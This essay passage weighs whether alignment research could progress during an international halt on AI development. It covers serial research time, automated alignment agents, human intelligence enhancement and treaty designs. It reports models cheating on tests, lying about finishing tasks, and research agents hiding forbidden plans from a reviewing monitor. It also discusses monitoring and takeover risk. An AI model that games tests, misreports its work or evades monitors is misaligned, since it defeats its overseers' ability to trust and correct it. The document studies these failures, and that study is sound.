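But a halt that began now would leave researchers with those stronger models, which are not yet fully aligned. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite figures on how models handle impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lies about having finished the task in 29% of samples. Researchers could work on failures like these for years without a new model.

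The years before GPT-3 are also a poor guide to a halt. Researchers had no capable models then, but during a halt they would keep the ones they had. The theorists also produced some ideas that people still use. In 2018 they proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, as a way to supervise AI on questions that people cannot easily answer. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute still discuss debate as a leading proposal, but they say it is unclear whether it would work for the hardest alignment research. Belrose could therefore reply that the theorists' ideas remain unproven eight years later.

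One of the reasons she gave for optimism about alignment also counts against her conclusion. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. They could still do this during a halt, and would have more time to work out what the numbers mean.

### Work that more researchers cannot speed up

People at MIRI think alignment research is limited mainly by time, especially time for work that has to be done one step after another. They have long disagreed with the idea that alignment researchers are waiting for better models.

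Weighing the farmer's four thousand pigs is parallel work. Ten helpers can do it in about a tenth of the time that one would take, because none of them has to wait for the others. Breeding a calmer pig is serial work. It takes ten generations at about a year each, and even a thousand helpers could not do it in one year, because each generation has to grow up before it can produce the next.

Soares, in *A note about differential technological development*, imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them side by side. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each and cannot be split up. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Adding more people would not make the research finish sooner.

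In this example, if superintelligence is 26 years away, work that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if that work also completes all 900 years of parallel research. Speeding up research also can no longer replace a pause. If superintelligence were four years away, the pause would have to last at least 21 years, however much anyone spent on research.

Soares admits that real research is messier than this, but he thinks serial time is a key resource. Thousands of people can observe how models behave, so he counts most of that work as parallel. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is more serial. He compares it to general relativity, which he thinks needed somebody to go away for years and rethink the basic ideas. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation, who learn the old framework young enough to replace it. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five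 years will not be enough, even for a very large field.

*Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, by Rob Bensinger, describes what Soares would do if he ran the world's AI research. He would stop capability work until people had thought of a plan that would probably succeed. He would continue both experiments and theory, because researchers already have plenty of systems to study and their understanding lags far behind what those systems can do. Soares grants that a more capable model would sometimes help. Researchers could learn a lot from a human-level AI if someone built one tomorrow, but he expects somebody would accidentally destroy the world with the same technology before researchers had learned enough.

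One reader of Soares's note objected that his examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers are much better at dividing up their work, as they have shown in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that thousands of engineers could help once somebody knew how.

Another reader doubted that people need a theory. A practical craft of alignment might be enough if it worked on the next generation of models and those models then helped people align the generation after that. The craft would have to stay ahead of capabilities throughout. The reader thought this would probably require, in practice, an agreement not to build anything more powerful than people knew how to align, which would be much like a series of halts.

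The serial view is a good reason to want more time, but researchers might not use it well. Someone at MIRI who had worked on alignment for ten years has remarked on how little intellectual progress can happen in that time. Another complaint is that skilled newcomers tend to start a new line of research instead of joining an existing one, so a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time. Both problems would presumably persist during a halt.

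### Should people stop later, with better models?

A conditional pause, which begins only when a danger sign appears, is meant to give researchers both time and stronger models. They would spend the pause studying the most capable models that people can safely have.

This is obviously attractive if some discoveries can only be made with a model above a certain level. A reader of *A note about differential technological development* gave an example from image recognition. Researchers cannot make sense of the features that a small network learns for reading handwritten digits, but they can mostly make sense of the features in much larger networks trained on photographs. Someone who had only the small network might have concluded that trying to understand a network's features was hopeless.

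An alignment researcher who argued for conditional pauses in the 2023 debate added that stopping later might give more serial time for alignment research. As models become more capable, the evidence of danger will probably become clearer, and governments will probably be willing to stop for longer. A pause might last six months if it begins before most people are worried, but ten years if it begins after a serious scare. A later pause is also easier to agree to, since nobody has to give up anything they are already doing.

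The main weakness of waiting to halt is that nobody knows which model is the last safe one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models can and will take over, and a 30% chance of catastrophe after the halt if people stop now. Waiting for one more generation is worthwhile only if studying it would bring that 30% below about 22%, because 10% + 90% × 22% is about 30%. These figures are invented, but a supporter of waiting has to make a guess of this kind, and the chance of a takeover is very hard to estimate. A test can show that a model has reached a threshold only after somebody has built the model.

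Supporters of conditional pauses can choose a threshold that a model would reach long before it was dangerous. The researcher who argued for these pauses thought this could make the risk of stopping too late tiny. But a more cautious threshold also gives researchers weaker models to study, which removes some of the reason for waiting to pause.

Soares worries instead that people would have little time once they got close. Several laboratories would probably make the same discoveries at about the same time, secrets would leak, and excited people would persuade themselves that continuing was fine. Events since then give him some support. In 2023, many people would probably have accepted an AI system's attack on another company as a danger sign. When such an attack happened in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work for a few weeks, and no agreement required the other laboratories to stop.

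Delaying a halt has also brought some of the expected benefits already. Researchers now have models that can plan, deceive and work for hours, which is much of what they lacked in 2023. A halt now would be fairly late by the standards of the 2023 debate.

### Can AI systems do the research?

Recent work suggests that researchers could do quite a lot with models that already exist. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to fix ten faults that people already know how to measure. The faults included deception, power seeking, inventing facts, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user who is wrong. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small, publicly available model:

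1. Other agents surveyed the earlier research, and all five agents read the survey.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the agent's code, and rejected it if it used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

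A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's result from 0.6 to 0.8, where the maximum was 1, scored 0.5. The program took the geometric mean of the scores from three to five tests, so a method that made no difference on one test scored zero overall, even if it did well on the others. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

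For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on another test that the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They nearly always reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the humans were paid $150.

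The comparison favoured the agents. The humans had to submit their ideas without trying them, while the agents could see what failed and change it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which could easily happen when an idea is tested once and never revised. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison, but as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

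Even so, the study is evidence against the idea that alignment research must stop when capability research does. The agents found ways to improve one of the small models even though it dated from 2024, which is roughly what Bensinger and Soares would expect. Claude Opus 4.8 would also remain available during a halt, so the agents could keep working throughout. The treaty would need to allow this. A ban on all training, or on all use of agents with tools, would stop the safety research too, as OpenAI's pauses partly did.

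In a second experiment, a weaker model aligned a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% in simulated audits, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This was a fairly easy test, because the two models were very close in ability and the early version had already had some training relevant to alignment. During a halt, researchers could repeat the experiment with many pairs of existing models, including pairs much further apart in ability.

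The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more determined to cheat might interfere with the scoring itself.

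### Would a million automated researchers be enough?

Soares could accept all of these results and still be worried, because he never thought that research that can be done in parallel was what held people back. The agents were doing this kind of research, with clear tests that other people had written and experiments that each took half an hour.

Some steps have to be done in order, however many agents are working. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Trammell is writing about how fast AI might improve itself, but alignment researchers also have to wait for experiments.

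Identical agents also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Bohr. In the sycophancy work, for example, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model judged novel, the agents produced more original methods. In the simulated audits, the new method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

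AI systems could shorten serial work by thinking faster than people. If the 25 years in Soares's example consisted entirely of thinking, a system that thought ten times as fast would need two and a half years. But it would have to be able to find the kind of new concepts he has in mind. If present models cannot do this, a halt would prevent anyone from building one that could.

### What existing models cannot tell us

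People may also be bad at judging the most important alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues are particularly worried about the final step, combining many results into an estimate of how safe the next model is. Suppose ten papers each give a reason to trust the model, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. AI systems doing the research are especially likely to share assumptions if they had the same training. They may also learn to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

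In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, as when physicists eventually concluded from experiments that light does not travel through an aether. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a company could rely on a mistaken assurance and release a dangerous model before alignment researchers find the error. A halt would give researchers more time, because an error in a paper about the next model could go uncorrected for ten years without causing deaths if nobody were allowed to build that model.

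A halt would also help with a problem that Chen and colleagues expect as models improve. Some faults may appear only when a model works for days, so each experiment will be slow, and alignment could fall behind capabilities because its results take longer. If capabilities stopped advancing, that delay would matter less.

How much researchers could learn from existing models depends on the question:

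| What researchers want to know | Could they find out during a halt? |
|---|---|
| How to reduce faults that people can already measure | Yes, and AI agents could do much of the work |
| Why models misbehave during tasks that last for days | Probably, if existing models can work for that long |
| Whether people can catch errors in research they are bad at judging | Partly, by giving non-experts questions that experts can answer |
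| What new faults a more capable model will have | Only by forecasting, which they could practise on past generations |
| Whether a method works on a superhuman model | They could not test it directly |

Researchers could practise forecasting by using what people knew about one generation of models to predict the faults of the next, then checking the prediction against what happened. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI system to do this. Researchers could begin without a new model because several generations already exist, but they could not check their forecast for the first model built after the halt.

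Belrose's objection is strongest for the last row of the table. Bowkis and colleagues agree that people can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, and that these methods may not work beyond that level. But lifting the halt would not provide a safe test either, because the test would require the very model that researchers are afraid of. They would have to predict how it would behave, which would probably take a much better theory of how models generalize from training to new situations. Developing that theory is likely to be slow, serial work, and some people doubt that present researchers are clever enough to do it, however long they have.

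## Could enhanced humans solve what present researchers cannot?

In its 2024 strategy, MIRI reported that Yudkowsky and Soares both think humanity should not attempt to align a superintelligence at its present level of ability. They would rather make some people more intelligent first and have those people work on alignment.

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mainly faults present researchers for being unable to tell when they have a solution. It compares alignment researchers to alchemists. An alchemist who wrongly thought he could turn lead into gold felt much the same as a physicist who knows how to do it. People usually survive such mistakes and learn from them, but the makers of a superintelligence with the wrong aims would not get a second try. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, made a similar case in an interview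 on The Trajectory, a programme about the future of AI. He stressed how optimistic people are about new projects and how rarely they get one right at the first real attempt.

He and Soares would like researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. They hope such people would notice when they were fooling themselves. They would still make mistakes but not be systematically overconfident. Nobody would need to align them first, because they would have ordinary human motives. An AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be clever enough to be dangerous.

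I am not sure that intelligence cures overconfidence. Isaac Newton was one of the cleverest people who ever lived, and he spent years on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they want people cleverer than Newton, but then their plan relies on a kind of person nobody has met. One listener to the interview suggested that it would be easier to build organizations that insist on being certain before they act. Airlines, for example, are much more careful than most of their employees. But airlines learned a lot of that care from crashes, and Yudkowsky thinks we can't risk learning that way with AI.

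Soares also favors enhancement because regulators could tell fairly easily whether it had worked, whereas they would struggle to tell when it was safe to resume AI development. This advantage is limited, because the enhanced researchers would eventually announce that they had solved alignment, and regulators would still have to decide whether to believe them.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy one form of enhancement. In IVF, a clinic fertilizes several eggs outside the body. A company can then read each embryo's DNA and add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to get a "polygenic score" for a trait such as intelligence. The parents can use these scores to choose which embryo to implant, without changing its DNA.

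The expected gain in IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos is roughly

gain = E(n) × 15 × √(V/2)

Here E(n) is how many standard deviations above average the best of n random draws from a bell curve tends to be, which is about 1.54 for ten draws. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. V is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves V because embryos with the same parents have only about half as much variance as unrelated people. If the score explains 10% of the variance, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos raises IQ by 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points, on average.

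| Embryos | V = 10% | V = 20% | V = 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 15.3 |

Gwern estimated in *Embryo selection* that choosing among ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points with the best score available in 2016, and could never gain more than about 9 with scores built from common variants. Scores have since moved a good part of the way to that limit. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes a score that explains 16.4% of the variance in a short reasoning test. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, the score's effect was 88% as large as among unrelated people. Correcting for the test's noise gives a within-family correlation of about 0.45 between the score and underlying ability, which corresponds to a V of about 20%, or 7 points from ten embryos.

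Nucleus Genomics, an American company, makes almost the same claim more dramatically. Its founder announced the product with the words "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company advertises a 14-point difference, but this is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have implanted an average embryo gain half of that.

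These figures warrant caution. The journal that published the sibling study warned that outsiders could not verify the score's accuracy, because its makers keep their method secret. An advertising watchdog told Nucleus to stop implying that it could accurately pick out the cleverest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The main American body for fertility doctors thinks clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, adds that researchers have not fully tested such scores on embryos. The intelligence scores work best for people of European ancestry. In a sample of African American children, the correlation was 64% as strong, which would cut the expected gain by about a third.

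If the 7-point gain is real and 100,000 couples of average intelligence each chose the best of ten embryos, the number of their children with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 135 to nearly 600. This would greatly benefit a country, but most of those children would be no cleverer than people who already work on alignment. A child conceived today could also hardly begin research before about 2047.

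### Editing genes

tsvibt, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), aims much higher. The author, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, works on human enhancement and wants many people seven standard deviations above average, with an IQ of about 205. Only about one person in a trillion would reach this level by chance, so there has probably never been one.

He thinks germline engineering is the method that will work. Germline changes are present from conception and pass to later generations. Scientists would have to do three things:

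1. Find out which variants raise intelligence, which polygenic scores already do well enough for his purposes.
2. Make a cell with many of those variants. They could edit a stem cell, combine chosen chromosomes from different cells, or get cells in a dish to go repeatedly through the division that produces eggs and sperm, keeping the best each time.
3. Give the cell's DNA the chemical marks that switch the right genes on and off, so that it can develop into a healthy baby. Nobody fully knows how to do this, and it is the main bottleneck.

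The possible gain is much larger than from choosing among embryos, because scientists would no longer be limited to the gene combinations two parents happened to produce. Suppose they raise a cell's polygenic score by 10 standard deviations. If the score explains a ninth of the variance in IQ, its correlation with IQ is a third, so IQ should rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. If the score explains 20%, the same calculation gives 67 points.

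These sums assume that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range anyone has measured. One enthusiast for gene editing pointed out that breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. A sceptic asked why intelligence should behave like a chicken's weight rather than like running speed, which soon reaches mechanical limits. The enthusiast agreed there would be limits, such as the size of the birth canal and the energy a brain uses.

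If a simple change could make people cleverer without any drawbacks, evolution should probably have produced it already. tsvibt replies that some of the drawbacks no longer matter much. A brain that needed an extra meal a day would have been a serious handicap in a famine, but most people could now feed it easily.

In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later sent him to prison. He had targeted a single gene, while intelligence depends on thousands. The enthusiast guessed that people could make healthy "supergeniuses" in five to eight years. Even if that is right, the first of them would not be doing research until the 2050s.

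Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, so a researcher who already understood alignment could have the treatment and return to work. But it is hard to get the editing machinery into enough brain cells, and the editing can damage their DNA. Many of the relevant genes also have their effect in childhood. So tsvibt estimates a gain of at most two or three standard deviations, and calls even that optimistic. An increase of 30 IQ points would still turn a very good researcher into an extraordinary one, but nobody has yet raised a person's intelligence this way.

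### Connecting brains, and copying them

A brain-computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from neurons, and sometimes to send signals back. Paralysed people have used implants to move a cursor by thinking. This doesn't make anyone better at solving hard problems, and tsvibt doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would, because nobody knows what the computer should send back.

He sees more promise in connecting distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, since neurons can already make use of one another. When he wrote, implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thought a major effect within one brain would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded. Linking two people might need only about a hundredth as many connections, so it could come much sooner, but it might be little better than a good conversation.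 Anyone it helped could start work almost immediately.

Whole-brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning a person's brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. If it worked, it would be by far the most powerful of these methods. A simulated researcher could think faster than a living one, which might shorten the 25-year tasks in Soares's example, and engineers could copy the simulation.

It also seems the furthest away. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and simulating one would take more than a wiring map. tsvibt says scientists have some understanding of what a neuron does within a second, but hardly any of the slower changes that thinking depends on.

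Partial success at brain emulation could be dangerous. A half-understood simulation of a brain might show AI developers how to build something far more capable, whose size would not be limited by a skull. Engineers would probably also fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever seemed to work, and could end up with a mind that resembled a person but had distorted values. Even an accurate copy of a very nice person might destroy everyone by accident if it became vastly more powerful than the rest of us. Supporters suggest uploading many different people and enhancing them slowly together, so that none gets far ahead. That might reduce the risk of such an accident, but it would not stop the research from speeding up AI. A treaty that halted AI might therefore have to restrict emulation too.

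MIRI's 2024 update gave uploading as its example of human enhancement. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is mostly about biotechnology, which seems better suited to a halt.

### Is there enough time?

A child conceived on the day the two ministers signed their fifteen-year treaty would be fourteen when the ministers met again to vote on lifting it. Most proposed pauses are much shorter. In the ratio model, more money could speed up the laboratory work, but children would still take just as long to grow up.

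Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They say enhancement cannot run alongside AI development, and that many enhanced researchers might need years or decades after growing up to solve alignment. As an illustration, if the biology took 7 years, growing up took 20 and the alignment research took 15, the halt would have to last 42 years.

One critic worries that surveillance technology is already so good that a country which becomes a dictatorship may never recover, so a long halt could leave more and more of the world under such governments. The gene-editing enthusiast answered that the world has generally become more democratic, and that AI is a greater danger than either tyranny or nuclear war. The trend toward democracy is not very reassuring about the next forty years, since it has had some bad reversals.

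Others say people should start now, so that there are trained scientists and working methods when a pause begins. This makes sense if the pause is likely to be short. It would also cost fairly little and provide a fallback if ordinary alignment research fails. Some people think alignment has gone slowly because the field is young and has had little money. Ten years of generous funding should show it if they are right, and enhancement may then be unnecessary. Otherwise, the first enhanced children might at least have been born by then.

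### Would cleverer people be more careful?

One worry is that many enhanced people would go to work for AI companies. tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, calls this a valid argument but thinks enhancement would reduce the danger overall. He begins with a "reversal test". Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, he says, and it would be a strange coincidence if our present level were exactly the safest. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce it.

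I doubt the first step of this argument. A less intelligent humanity might have taken another thousand years to invent computers, and would have been safe from AI in the meantime.

tsvibt's other arguments are better. Doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm, just as operating on a patient takes far more skill than cutting him open. If so, extra intelligence should help people trying to make AI safe more than it helps careless people. Smarter AI developers might also find the danger harder to ignore, especially if most of the smartest people they knew refused to join them. tsvibt admits that very intelligent people can still rationalize. A large salary and shares in the company would give an engineer strong reasons to dismiss the danger.

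Some object that the world needs wisdom more than cleverness. He replies that good judgement is itself difficult thinking, so better brains should improve it. This is plausible if wisdom means foreseeing consequences, but less so if it means caring about them. The pig farmer avoided the subject of what pigs feel because he had a mortgage, and another 50 IQ points might only have made him better at justifying that.

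A working halt would make some of this less worrying, because enhanced people could not legally build more capable AI while it lasted. They could also be useful even if they never solved alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also from the book's website, suggests that they might design better treaties and institutions. They might also advance medicine enough that people had less reason to take risks with AI to find cures. But they would also be well placed to help somebody violate the halt.

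### Would people allow it?

Americans seem surprisingly open to choosing embryos for intelligence. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But choosing between embryos is a much smaller step than altering one. Many countries ban germline engineering, and tsvibt expects it to be the most politically contentious of all the enhancement methods.

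One objection to genetically enhancing babies is that they cannot consent. tsvibt replies that scientists could also choose genes that made the baby exceptionally healthy and sane. This answers the fear that the child would suffer, but somebody would still have created her in the hope that she would solve a particular problem, and she might want to do something else with her life.

Cost is another objection. In *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil.'*, an extract from their 2026 book, the bioethicist Daphne Martschenko and the sociologist Sam Trejo fear that the technology will make existing inequality partly genetic. In the United States, a cycle of IVF costs $15,000 to $20,000, and companies charge $1,000 to $2,500 or more to analyse each embryo. Choosing among ten embryos could therefore cost $25,000 to $45,000, even if one cycle produced them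 all. Governments could pay for everyone. tsvibt also wants wide access, because a small enhanced group might escape the majority's control, while a population that was smarter overall would be better at restraining its worst members.

A programme that produced only a few hundred researchers would be cheaper and probably faster, but it would create a small group of this kind, which would then build a superintelligence. One critic asks why anyone frightened of machines smarter than people should be comfortable with people of IQ 300 who still crave status. Yudkowsky and Soares say they want to enhance only people who are visibly kind, only modestly, and within a well-designed institution. They concede that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab, which is the problem the second minister has complained about since the treaty was signed. They claim that this problem is easier to solve than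 aligning a machine, and that may well be true.

They don't ask supporters of a halt to agree with them about any of this. They think people can shut down AI development together and argue afterwards about whether to ban or subsidize enhancement. This would make a treaty easier to sign. But if the enhancement method takes at least twenty years to produce its first researcher, each year spent arguing lengthens the halt by a year.

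## What do the detailed plans say would happen during a halt, and how would it end?

Researchers at MIRI and at the AI Futures Project have each described a long halt in detail, including where the chips would be and who would inspect them. Their plans differ most over whether AI should become more capable before the longest stop begins.

### MIRI's draft: stop now

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier report from MIRI, argued that humanity should make sure it can halt AI development in case governments ever want to. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty those governments could sign. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone,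 the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

The draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and anyone may do smaller ones. The upper limit is low enough that the makers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, could not legally train it again. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build systems for particular jobs, such as driving cars.

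To enforce this, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, would take about two years to reach the upper limit. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers.

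Counting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. After five years at that rate, a training run of about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is small enough to need no approval, would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also bans research towards more capable general AI, although Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

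The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that governments could always end a long halt early. They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record of solving problems that goes back years.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
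- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems.
- A single, globally monitored project develops AI cautiously.

Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, which would please the second minister. But Scher and colleagues don't say how many years of success would be enough or which experts would have to agree.

They admit that no government is ready to sign, so they propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and adding restrictions as political support grows. They don't want governments to wait for better AI before acting. Once someone trains a model that can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough, and inspectors must also watch what people use the model for. Such a model may exist soon, given how much alignment research AI agents can already do.

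### Plan A: slow down, then stop near human level

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what its authors call Plan A. They present it as a recommendation, and don't predict that it will happen. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but America and China delay it until 2040:

1. In 2029, the two countries agree to a deal and declare their computing power. The whole world temporarily stops training new models.
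2. After long negotiations, training resumes under new rules. Companies must publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. AI improves every year, but nobody may let it improve itself rapidly.
3. In 2035, AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and development pauses.
4. In 2040, development restarts.

Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

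Plan A is fairly detailed about what would happen during a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes its stages in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Developers first have AI systems monitor one another, while teams of people test those defences by attacking them. They then use better training and better ways of seeing inside models to build honest, expert-level systems. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment until they can design something that people understand well or can even prove safe. Kokotajlo thinks that people working alone would probably need more than ten years, but that with the help of a billion honest AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast, they might plausibly finish in a few.

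Meanwhile, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The government pays everyone a dividend. Companies in several countries reach the same level of AI, so no single company or president controls all of it. Plan A gives the second minister some of what he wanted before superintelligence arrives. But *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also describes an epilogue that may alarm him, in which people hand over control to the AI systems once they are certain that the systems are fully aligned.

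Kokotajlo's team would let the pause continue indefinitely past 2040 if nobody had solved alignment. Ending it would therefore depend mainly on solving alignment, and people would have to agree on what "solved" meant. Even if all the research were public, it would be hard to judge whether alignment had been solved, because failures can stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to act on them.

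### Why not stop completely?

The AI Futures Project calls a complete stop "Plan S". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports the project's two main objections to it. The first is that treaties eventually fail, as the START treaties on nuclear weapons did after about thirty years, and the race might then resume in worse conditions. The second is that a longer stop gives somebody more time to build a superintelligence in secret. The project would still prefer Plan S if it thought that the deal was stable and that more capable AI would add more danger than help. It also likes a version in which the world stops for several years, plans what to do next, and then resumes development.

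Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about getting help from stronger AI. They think early human-level systems may not be able to solve the alignment problems of a superintelligence, and that people may not be able to trust or control these early systems. One supporter of a shutdown thinks the two plans would end in much the same way, since the body running MIRI's treaty could also approve more capable models once developers had shown they were safe. A supporter of Plan A replies that MIRI's treaty would slow practical safety research, so developers would have less evidence that their models were safe.

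In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's authors estimates the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown that makes no exception for safety research, and 95% with ten years of Plan A done well. These figures are guesses, and the last one conflicts with Kokotajlo's estimate of a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, which would leave at most about an 85% chance of a great future. The two estimates may be for different levels of competence in carrying out the plan. The plan's authors also think there is only a 5–20% chance that anything like Plan A will happen.

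### An extra year or two, or no end at all

Amodei wants a much shorter delay. In September 2026, two months after employees at AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he hoped to gain an extra year or two. A slowdown like this needs no restart date because development never stops, but someone still has to judge developers' evidence at the checkpoints he suggests.

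Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* is at the other extreme. It argues for closing "the gates" to human-level general AI and superintelligence, and for building other kinds of AI instead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Aguirre for the view that people should never develop AI beyond certain levels. A treaty based on that view would contain no condition for lifting its limits, because its drafters would want them to be permanent.

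| Plan | What stops | What continues | How long | What permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs and research towards more capable general AI | Use of existing models, narrow AI, small training runs | Possibly decades | Success in alignment and agreement among experts, with details left open |
| Plan A | All new training at first, and later anything beyond top human experts | Slow, public research until 2035, then alignment work by AI | About five years for the main pause | A solution to alignment, with no limit on the wait |
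| Amodei's pacing | Nothing completely | Slower development | An extra year or two | No restart needed |
| Aguirre's closed gates, as Finke reads him | AI beyond certain levels | Other kinds of AI | Permanently | Nothing |

### The purpose of an agreement decides when it should end

Finke studies how governments might relax a limit on training once they have agreed to it. An ideal condition for relaxing the limit would be met exactly when the danger had passed. But governments can't write such a condition without agreeing on which danger they were worried about.

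Success in alignment would meet the first minister's condition for ending the halt. But if her colleague signed the treaty to prevent a coup, that success could make the treaty more necessary, because an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to someone planning a coup.

Finke grades several possible conditions:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real danger? | Easy to verify? | Leaves countries free to decide? |
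|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents for some time | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low |

Any of these could go wrong if people had a strong interest in the result. AI companies would work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty set, whether or not this made anyone safer. Somebody who wanted to keep the treaty could cause AI accidents on purpose. A council of experts might do better, but its members could be more concerned about unemployment or more cautious about extinction than governments are, and governments might then refuse to be bound by its decision.

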